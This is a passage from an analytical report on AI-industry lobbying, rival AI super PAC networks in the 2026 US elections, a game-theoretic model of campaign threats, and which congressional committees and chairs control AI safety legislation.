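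At Schruers's December panel, Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, was not confident that a comprehensive one would pass. Schruers expected some federal movement, though perhaps not a comprehensive law. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November, so developers may soon face the ten-state problem.

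### What the lobbying figures can show

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, while OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases. Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million, more than three times its 2024 total. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025.

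These figures are weak evidence about lobbying on preemption. A disclosure form lists the issues and often the bills that a client lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each. The moratorium was one clause in a huge tax bill, so a company that listed the bill may have been lobbying about corporate taxes. Bloomberg Government counted a lobbying firm's fee if the filing mentioned any of a long list of terms, including self-driving cars and smart glasses. It left out what companies spent on in-house lobbyists. Some of the money came from the AI industry's opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

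Some work doesn't appear in lobbying disclosures. For example, the firm Forbes Tate Partners advises TurbineOne, a defence AI company, on its messaging about AI but is not registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

The quarterly totals are a rough test of whether spending follows events in Congress. Firms earned almost $92 million in the first three quarters of 2025, or about $31 million a quarter. In the fourth quarter, which included the defence bill and the executive order, they earned $37.2 million, about a fifth more. That was 38 per cent above the fourth quarter of 2024, which implies about $27 million then. Steady growth between those two quarters would have produced about $95 million in the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than firms earned. Most of the late rise therefore looks like the general trend, with perhaps a small surge on top.

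Meta's spending did not surge in the fourth quarter. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* puts it at $19.79 million for the first three quarters, an average of $6.6 million per quarter, which leaves $6.5 million for the fourth. Minkin's analysis for the reform group Issue One found that eight large technology and AI companies spent a combined $36 million in the first half of 2025, while the moratorium was before Congress. That total was a record, but spending was rising anyway.

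Even a clear jump in lobbying in the fourth quarter would be hard to interpret, because Congress was also deciding whether to limit chip exports in the same defence bill. The proposed limits, which Congress dropped, gave Nvidia and its competitors strong reason to lobby that quarter whatever happened to state AI laws.

### Whether the lobbying failed

The companies spent heavily and did not get preemption. The moratorium passed the House quietly but failed in the Senate once governors and attorneys general attacked it, which fits the farm evidence that organised interests do best on issues few people follow. The state officials probably mattered more than publicity alone. They had laws and federal grants to defend, and many were Republicans, whom Republican senators could not ignore as easily as a newspaper editorial.

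Republicans controlled Congress and the White House in both years, so the obstacles were disagreement among Republicans and, outside reconciliation, the need for Democratic votes in the Senate. Divided government will be a further obstacle to any federal safety law from January 2027, when a Democratic Congress will face Trump's veto.

Congress passed no safety law, but that was a success for companies that wanted no federal rules only if Congress would otherwise have passed some, and there is little sign that it would have. Trump and Johnson kept opposing legislation after OpenAI had asked for it, so opposition from OpenAI cannot have been holding Congress back in September 2026. Earlier lobbying and donations may have helped form Trump's and Johnson's views. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and AI investors spent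 heavily in the 2026 elections in support of a single national standard. But Trump also had his own reasons for opposing legislation, including competition with China. The industry did not escape regulation either, since the state laws it wanted to override remained.

Lobbying had its clearest effect on what Congress discussed. In June 2025, before the Senate vote, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer predicted that preemption would "become a mainstay in any serious AI legislation". Preemption lost 99 to 1, a margin that would normally keep an idea out of Congress for years, but it returned within five months and was part of both leading federal proposals in 2026. The White House also wanted it, so the companies were not solely responsible for its return. By 2026, though, its sponsors in Congress were offering binding safety duties in exchange, which the moratorium's supporters had not had to do.

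## Super PACs in the 2026 elections

Lobbyists had not obtained preemption from Congress by the November 2026 elections. Since August 2025, AI investors had also been building a network of super PACs to elect members who would support preemption, and backers of stricter safety rules had built a rival network. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker's figure of $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

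### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the main industry network, had received $125.79 million by 29 October 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Together, these donors supplied more than 99 per cent of the money. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

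OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the network, although the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) says OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network. Leading the Future told Newsday that it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says that Leading the Future and a newer group, Innovation Council Action, both want a single national framework in place of state laws.

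The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to block state action before Congress has adequate rules of its own. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with the Republican Chris Stewart. The two networks are closer on policy than they appear in their advertising. CNBC notes that both support some safeguards and agree on issues such as protecting children online.

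Public First's non-profit arm has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The group doesn't publish its donors' names, but Anthropic disclosed its own gifts. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending those gifts on elections. That condition has a limited effect, because using Anthropic's money for policy work leaves the group more of its other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money.

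Meta focuses its election spending on the states. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* reports that Meta funds super PACs in Texas and California, and that Meta and Google both support another one for California's legislative races. Federal spending totals leave out state races, even though states have passed all the US AI safety laws so far.

### How a threat can work without being carried out

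*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) explains how a group could influence legislators while spending very little. Most models of campaign money consider only what a donor gives to the candidate whose help it wants. Chamon and Kaplan's model also includes the donor's threat to fund that candidate's opponent.

In their model, helping the group costs a candidate votes, so we can measure the help by the campaign money needed to win those votes back. Let *M* be the most the group can give to one candidate, and let *x* and *y* be what it actually gives to candidates A and B. If A refuses to help, A gets nothing and B gets *M*. A will therefore provide help worth up to

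*M* + *x* − *y*,

and B, who faces the same threat, will provide up to

*M* + *y* − *x*.

Suppose the group can give $10,000 but gives $2,000 to A. It gets $12,000 worth of help from A if A wins, and $8,000 from B if B wins. Without the threat, the same gift would have bought only $2,000 worth of help from A.

Giving A another dollar increases A's help by a dollar's worth but reduces B's by the same amount, so it makes sense only if A is clearly more likely to win. Let *v* be the value to the group of each dollar's worth of help, and let *p* be A's chance of winning. A first dollar to A is worth giving only if

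*v* × (2*p* − 1) > 1.

If *v* is 10, the group gives only when *p* is above 55 per cent. In a closer race it gives nothing, even though both candidates promise it $10,000 worth of help. The model predicts that groups seeking favours will give mainly to likely winners and never to both sides of a race. Groups that want to change who holds office should give mainly in close races.

House elections from 1984 to 1990 broadly fit these predictions. PACs that divided their money between the parties gave an average of $182,000 to each candidate who won easily and $133,000 to each candidate in a close race, in 2010 dollars. PACs that favoured one party gave an average of $112,000 to each easy winner and $161,000 to each candidate in a close race. Even in the closest races, only 7.4 per cent of the money from PACs that supported both parties went to both candidates in matching amounts.

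This pattern doesn't show that anyone made a threat. A PAC that wanted only access would also favour likely winners and see little point in funding both candidates. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document. Their data exclude independent spending and their model excludes primaries, but AI super PACs rely on independent spending, most of it in primaries.

Their sugar example shows both the power of threats and a limit on it. In 1998, 11 sugar PACs each had at least $10,000 in reserve, so together they could have threatened each House winner with $110,000 in donations to an opponent. Across 435 seats, that comes to $48 million, about 40 times what sugar PACs gave to House candidates. But this total counts the same reserves repeatedly. Sugar PACs held only about $800,000 altogether, enough to carry out the threat against about seven members, so it works only if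 few members defy it at once.

Super PACs can make much larger threats because no law caps their spending. Chamon and Kaplan predicted that the 2010 court decisions would increase interest groups' influence but might lead large groups to spend less, because their threats would often be enough.

### Why a threat needs a reputation

The model assumes that the group will carry out its threat. But once a safety law has passed, spending millions to defeat a legislator who backed it doesn't repeal it. The group has a reason to spend the money only if doing so makes other legislators more cautious later.

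The banking section's approach can be extended to threats. Suppose that punishing a legislator costs *K*, and that a group known to carry out its threats gains help worth *V* in each later election cycle. If the group's continuation factor is *d*, punishment is worthwhile when

*K* ≤ *V* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

If *K* is $8 million, *V* must be at least about $1.4 million a cycle for an established group with a factor of 0.855, and about $9.8 million for a group with a factor of 0.45. Legislators therefore have more reason to doubt a threat from a group that may not exist in two years.

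A new group can try to remove that doubt by showing that it has a lot of money and by punishing someone early. Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and it chose the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as its first target.

A group can influence legislators with a successful threat without spending anything, whereas it has to pay each time a promise works. But a group that nobody fears may also spend little, so low spending is not evidence that a threat worked.

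### The primary in New York's 12th district

New York's 12th congressional district covers the centre of Manhattan. Democrats have a seven-to-one advantage there, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, so the June primary would effectively decide who replaced the retiring Jerry Nadler. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025.

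An early advertisement against Bores argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Leaflets sent to voters attacked him from the left for having worked at the data analysis company Palantir, according to Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*. Yet Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The leaflets were evidently meant to appeal to Manhattan Democrats, regardless of what the network's donors thought of Palantir.

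Think Big spent $8.3 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy, spent about $15 million for him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarises a CNBC analysis. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher figure of $19 million for Bores because it counts all the super PACs that favour safety rules. One of these, You Can Push Back, was launched by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen and had spent nearly $2 million on Bores by mid-June. Sledge puts the two main networks' combined spending on both sides of the race at $21.3 million.

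On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 35 per cent to 39. It is hard to say whether the $8 million changed the result, because observers had expected Lasher to win and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported him with $10 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also lists endorsements from Bloomberg, Governor Hochul and Nadler, for whom Lasher once worked.

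The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin had reason to call the attacks a failure, but they made Bores much better known and brought him allies with more money than his attackers. With a four-point margin, $8 million in advertising could have mattered, but nobody knows how Bores would have done without either network.

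Lasher also supported AI regulation, so his victory did not give the industry a vote against it. According to Axios, he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. He had also written Assembly bills to study AI's effect on jobs and limit banks' use of it in lending decisions. Dollars & Sense, citing Politico, says that Bores was often the only Democrat to vote against Lasher's bills, so Lasher may be the stricter of the two on everyday uses of AI. In his victory speech, Lasher told the companies on both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

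Congress lost a potential member with technical training who had already negotiated a safety law with developers. But he would have been one junior member out of 435, and the seat's position on AI rules hardly changed. So the main return on the $8 million would have to come from its effect on other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the networks' strategies were partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

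That signal was weaker than it might have been, because another network spent money defending Bores. Chamon and Kaplan's model includes only one interest group. With two, a legislator has to compare the likely attack with the likely help, and the two networks together spent about $7 million more for Bores than against him. Bores still lost, but another sponsor might conclude that a safety bill attracts more supporting money than opposing money.

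Carrying out the threat also seems to have hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly following the Bores race. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. If the Bores race was the main reason for Brockman's decision, the $8 million attack also cost the network $25 million that it could have used to threaten another candidate.

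### Why the spending totals differ

Reports of how much the networks spent differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| Count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | The two main networks, primaries | $50.7 million |
| UA.News, from CNBC | Both sides, primaries | About $26 million for the industry side, $32.1 million for the safety side |
| UA.News, from CNBC | Both sides, general election to 20 October | About $8 million and $6.9 million |
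| Stan, from the tracker | All AI super PACs, House and Senate races | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | Each network's total spending | At least $54 million for Leading the Future, more than $63 million for Public First |

The first four rows rely on Federal Election Commission reports of spending for or against federal candidates. CNBC's figure for primaries is higher than Sledge's, probably because it includes groups outside the two networks. CNBC's overall total of $78.5 million is close to the tracker's, but the amounts in the table add up to only $73 million, so UA.News's summary must leave something out.

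The NDTV Profit figures are larger because they cover more than federal races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Public First reported its total itself, and the network has an interest in looking well funded.

Leading the Future raised about $126 million, spent at least $54 million, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. That leaves as much as $50 million unaccounted for, some of which probably went on issue advertising, staff and consultants. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

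### Who won, and the Democratic wave

With two races still undecided, NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported and 10 of the 17 Public First supported. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, which makes its record less impressive. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The final share may be somewhat higher because the networks were still spending in the last days of the campaign.

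Observers told Sledge that the networks avoided close races because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another possible explanation comes from Chamon and Kaplan's model, in which a group seeking favours gives to likely winners. The model fits the primaries less well, because most of the primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, as we would expect if donors were trying to change who holds office. The Bores race alone took 42 per cent of the two networks' primary spending.

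Public First backed fewer winners, but some had strong records on AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, also won a House seat. California and Colorado had already revised or replaced the two men's best-known proposals, but both will be able to write federal bills.

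Leading the Future's largest general-election loss came in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans whom American Mission supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

These defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Republicans were losing across the country. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* says that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Money from other sources did not save Republicans either. Elon Musk spent $205 million in Texas on a losing Senate candidate, and the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, lost all five of its top races.

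In the closest races, party seems to have mattered more than which AI network supported a candidate. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz beat the Republican Scott Singer. The industry's network, Leading the Future, had supported Moskowitz in his primary, and Public First had supported Singer in his. The Democrat also won in South Carolina, against the industry's candidate. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost.

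None of this proves that the advertising had no effect. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that the money for Graham arrived in the final weeks, as her seat looked increasingly at risk. Donors who step in when candidates are in trouble will often back losers, even if their money wins some votes. Leading the Future's record in safe seats, by contrast, looks better than it was because those candidates were likely to win without its help.

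An effect should be easier to detect in primaries, because the candidates belong to the same party. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after American Mission spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent, but a margin that large suggests he might have lost anyway. Valerie Foushee narrowly won a Democratic primary in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million in help from Public First. Money more plausibly changed the result there, but there is no comparison to show what would have happened without it.

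### What voters thought about AI

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Exit polling found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But earlier in the year, the polling firm Blue Rose Research had found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters.

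Opinion may have changed over the summer, but the questions also differed. Someone can call AI a major factor while caring more about prices, and a question that mentions data centres also makes people think about electricity bills, water and land. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. That is strong evidence that voters oppose the buildings, but weaker evidence that they want laws on catastrophic risk. On that subject, a CNBC survey found that 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32 per cent wanted development to continue.

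The super PACs' advertisements mostly avoided AI and instead praised candidates for supporting Trump or for standing up to drug companies. Winning votes this way earns a super PAC the legislator's gratitude, but it doesn't show that voters support the super PAC's AI policy.

### Spending followed the election calendar

The timing prediction is only half right for AI super PACs, whose spending rose around elections but not clearly around votes in Congress. About 74 per cent of their federal spending went to primaries. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for the Republican Chris Gober before the March primary, and the largest sums in New York were for the June primary. The spending reports show no comparable surge when the House draft on preemption appeared in June or during the Senate talks in September.

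Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI bought more than $5 million of issue advertising in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas in September and October. But the Ohio advertisements don't look like an attempt to influence the Senate talks. They praised data centres for creating jobs and ran during a close Senate race in which data centres were a leading issue.

The spending that coincided most closely with a decision on a bill was Think Big's campaign against Bores in December 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. But Bores had just begun his campaign for Congress, so the election could also explain the timing.

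Farm PACs gave directly to legislators, so they could time their cheques to a vote. A super PAC pays for advertising, which has little effect when no election is near. A threat also depends on money the group has not yet spent. The networks' failure to spend around votes is therefore evidence against a direct trade of money for votes, but much weaker evidence against deterrence.

Reserves are more informative. Leading the Future had $31 million left after most of the primaries, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Shortly before the election, Bot Mutiny put the reported cash of Leading the Future's network at $34 million. A group that wanted only to win seats would have had little reason to save so much while control of Congress was at stake. Leading the Future may have been keeping the money to influence the next Congress, or it may have decided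 that AI money would hurt candidates in close races. The campaign against Bores cost about $8 million, so $34 million would pay for four like it. Legislators who act together therefore have much less to fear than a lone sponsor.

### Whether any legislator backed down

Leading the Future describes its aims more mildly than its critics do. It said it focused on primaries because spending there did more to raise candidates' profiles and shape their approach to AI policy. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, accused Anthropic and its allies of trying to buy Bores a seat, but after the primary he said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favoured a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says the network meant to intimidate legislators into leaving AI safety alone. Public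 First, by contrast, tells legislators that they can count on its support if they lead on regulation.

Neither NDTV Profit nor Miller and colleagues name a legislator who changed a vote or dropped a bill out of fear of the spending. The closest thing to direct evidence is the guess by one of Lapowsky's sources that the super PAC had scared Hochul. Legislators who gave in would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of admissions is weak evidence that none did.

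The evidence that some politicians were not deterred is stronger. Illinois legislators passed a law with mandatory audits while the networks were spending heavily on primaries. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked super PAC money in his campaign and won a seat in the state Senate. Donalds won in Florida with Leading the Future's help but disagreed with the network on its main issue, coming out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

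Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, argues that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI money. As with farm policy, this is more likely to be true of a well-publicised vote than of the details of a bill.

A fairer test of deterrence would compare state legislators who were already working on AI safety bills when Leading the Future named Bores as its target. The network's main committees spend on federal races, so if the threat worked, legislators planning to run for Congress should have dropped or weakened their bills more often than those who weren't. Researchers would also have to account for the possibility that ambitious politicians moderate their positions anyway.

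Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 elections. After its losses, its spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The network therefore needs only 41 senators to block a federal law its donors dislike. Many of the candidates it helped were likely to win without its help.

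## Congressional committees that handle AI, and who funds their members

Interest-group theory predicts that an industry will give most to the sitting members whose committee controls its bills, as banks and other industries did. This is harder to test for AI because no single committee controls AI bills. AI super PACs also spent most of their federal money on primaries, often to help candidates who were not yet in Congress and so fall outside the prediction. Democrats will take over both chambers on 3 January 2027, and the change of chairs will give researchers a good opportunity to test the prediction.

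### Who has authority over AI safety bills

| Committee | Role in AI policy | Senior or next-in-line Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Drafted the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws; received the FRONTIER Act | Frank Pallone |
| House Science | Federal research and technical standards | Zoe Lofgren |
| House Judiciary | Privacy, surveillance and intellectual property | Jamie Raskin |
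| Senate Commerce | Would have handled the 2026 Senate draft on AI models | Maria Cantwell |
| Senate Judiciary | Held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 | Sheldon Whitehouse |

The description of House Judiciary's role comes from *The Hill Republican who could get deal* (2026). House Science matters because audits need standards, and the committee has approved a bill that would give the government's AI standards body a permanent basis in law, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. House Science could therefore influence what auditors check even if another committee wrote the audit requirement.

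In December 2025 House Democrats created a commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee, with Lofgren and Pallone as ex officio co-chairs (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). The commission had no formal power over bills, but on 4 June 2026, the day Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, its three leaders announced that they did not support it (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). Trahan, a Democrat, faced opposition from her own party's commission before any committee had considered the text.

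A company can also face several committees over one subject. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects statements in which members of at least six committees demanded answers about Nvidia in November 2026, mostly about its chief executive and its chip sales to China.

### Why divided authority weakens repeated dealing

In the banking section's example, the legislator could help the group in every round. Suppose instead that the group's issue comes before the legislator's committee with chance *q* in each round. A legislator who takes the money and does nothing saves *c* now, but gives up an expected gain of *q* × (*w* − *c*) in every later round. With a continuation factor of *d*, keeping faith is at least as good if

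*q* × (*w* − *c*) × *d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *c*,

which simplifies to

*w* ≥ *c* × [1 + (1 − *d*) / (*q* × *d*)].

An established legislator (*d* = 0.855, *c* = 40) needs a payment of 46.8, as before, when the same committee handles the issue every time. If five committees are equally likely to get each bill, *q* is 0.2 and the required payment rises to 73.9. With eight committees, it rises to 94.3. The work is worth only 80, so the trade fails even though nobody is about to leave.

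Real bills often go to several committees at once. That keeps *q* higher, but one committee can then undo another's changes. This makes the work of any one committee worth less to the donor, just as a legislator's help was worth less in New York because the governor could rewrite the bill.

Dividing authority over AI among several committees hinders donors who want Congress to pass a bill more than donors who want to stop one. A developer seeking preemption needs cooperation from most of the committees with jurisdiction over the bill. To block a safety law, a developer may need only one chair who is reluctant to advance it, although party leaders can sometimes bypass a chair.

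### Three claims about committees and money

Studies of members who gained or lost committee seats give good evidence that donors give to members because of the seats they hold. The studies do not establish two other claims that people often confuse with this one: that legislators seek the seats donors value, and that committees exist because donors and legislators cannot make enforceable contracts.

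Jenkins (2021), in *Paying-to-Play*, compared the committees that House members requested between 1991 and 2009 with the ones they got. Members who requested the most prestigious committees gave more to their party and its candidates, and the party panels that assign seats more often granted the first choices of members who gave more. In the raw data, though, larger gifts were associated with success only for requests to join prestigious committees. Energy and Commerce was one of these committees for most of the period, while Judiciary and Science were not.

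The parties set fairly explicit prices for committee seats. For the 2020 elections, the House Democrats' campaign committee set dues ranging from $150,000 for junior members to $1 million for the Speaker, with higher sums for seats on Energy and Commerce and three other committees. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Kathleen Rice competed for an Energy and Commerce seat, several Democrats objected that Ocasio-Cortez had refused to pay her dues, and Rice got the seat.

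The association Jenkins shows may not be causal, because members who are good at raising money may also be good at winning over colleagues. Members may also want a powerful committee for reasons unrelated to donors. But if party dues help members get seats, an industry's money can come before the seat as well as after it, as Fouirnaies and Hall found in the states.

The claim about why committees exist has the least support. If specialised committees bring in more contributions, legislators have a reason to create one for a rich new industry like AI. In February 2025 Obernolte was pushing for a House select committee on AI, but he said existing committees suspected him of wanting to take their authority (Axios, *What we're hearing Obernolte on AI approps and more*, 2025). Their resistance suggests that authority over AI is valuable, but an ambitious chair would value it even without company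 contributions.

### What is known about the money

Most AI election money could not have gone into PAC contributions because the legal limits are too low. A PAC that gave the maximum of $10,000 to all 535 members of Congress would spend $5.35 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers and a few executives and investors to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors.

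By the end of June 2026, the two main networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Nearly half went to the Bores race. The rest averages roughly $580,000 for each of the other candidates, or 58 times what a PAC may give a candidate directly.

CNBC sorts this spending by network and race, not by committee, and several well-known beneficiaries were not on any committee. Chris Gober and Scott Wiener had never served in Congress, and Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean had left it years before. Donors cannot know which committees such candidates will join, so backing them fits an attempt to change who holds office better than an attempt to buy committee work.

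Two sitting members fit the committee prediction more closely. Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported in his primary, is on the House Judiciary Committee. Foushee became a leader of the AI commission in December 2025, and Public First spent heavily on her primary in March 2026. But her race was also close, so a group that only wanted to help an ally win would have had reason to spend on it too.

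Critics of the commission think its leaders had industry money and other ties before they got their posts. Sludge's *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) ranks them among the House Democrats closest to the large technology companies. Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) makes the same complaint, citing the leaders' legislative records, investments and campaign finance. Foushee fits this criticism poorly, because the network that spent so much on her wants stronger safeguards.

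Some money goes to the leaders who influence committee appointments. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, received $150,000 from executives at Anduril, a military AI company, and $44,300 from an executive at Palantir, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. The Palantir executive's money probably went to party funds that Jeffries helped to raise, because $44,300 is far above the limit for donations to a candidate but is exactly the yearly limit for donations to a national party committee.

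Contributions from the PACs of Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon would be a better test than any of these examples. The PACs' filings list every contribution to a candidate by date, so researchers can match the contributions to committee rosters. Simply comparing members on and off a committee would still be misleading, because a company may be giving for reasons other than AI. Energy and Commerce, for example, also handles telecommunications, energy and health.

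### Whose view prevailed in the Senate hearings

Committee members also choose whose arguments Congress hears in public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* lists the 21 witnesses at the six hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held under Democratic control. Eight worked for technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of Nvidia. Three more combined research with industry ties, and two had left the industry. The other witnesses were academics, news media executives and a state election official, and none represented a trade union or a consumer group. The paper's text does not match its list, counting ten industry representatives among sixteen witnesses.

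The study identifies three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead so that it reflects American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change. At the second hearing, subcommittee chairman Richard Blumenthal mentioned both among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said he did not expect a pause in AI development.

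It is less clear that senators got these ideas from the industry. The study pairs Dally's remark that the AI genie was already out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Such beliefs also did not always lead to light regulation. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced models to have a licence.

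Companies also had private access to senators through nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organised in 2023. The Senate released no comprehensive record of them, so researchers cannot study whose framing prevailed there as they can with the hearings. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills. However, they had objected to the forums in advance, and Schumer instead blames Republicans for abandoning the talks.

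### The new chairs and members

A Democratic Party panel recommends House committee chairs, weighing merit, length of service and commitment to the party's agenda. House Democrats then vote, and the full House confirms the list, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). It lists Raskin, Cantwell and Whitehouse as expected chairs. Whitehouse is next in line because Dick Durbin is retiring.

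Parties usually divide House committee seats in proportion to their strength in the chamber, and minority members usually stay on when their party wins control, according to National Law Review. Five of the 19 Democrats on House Judiciary are leaving. If the committee keeps 44 seats and Democrats take 60 per cent of them, they will have about 26 seats, of which roughly a dozen will be open.

That could help Wiener and Manny Rutinel, two newly elected members who wrote state AI laws. Leaders had not settled new members' committee assignments by early December. Energy and Commerce would give them the most say over the FRONTIER Act, but newcomers rarely get a seat there. Judiciary has more room, and Science is usually easier to join.

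The likely chairs have different records on AI. In October 2026 Cantwell published six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

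Lofgren opposed SB 1047 in 2024. She promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" when she announced her bid to chair the House Science Committee (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026)). But she does not want Congress to override state laws while it has passed nothing itself, according to remarks published by House Science Committee Democrats.

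More than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to choose committee chairs who support binding rules, oppose preemption and refuse money from technology super PACs, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The last condition would be hard to meet because a chair can turn down contributions but cannot stop a super PAC from buying advertisements.

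### The proposed select committee

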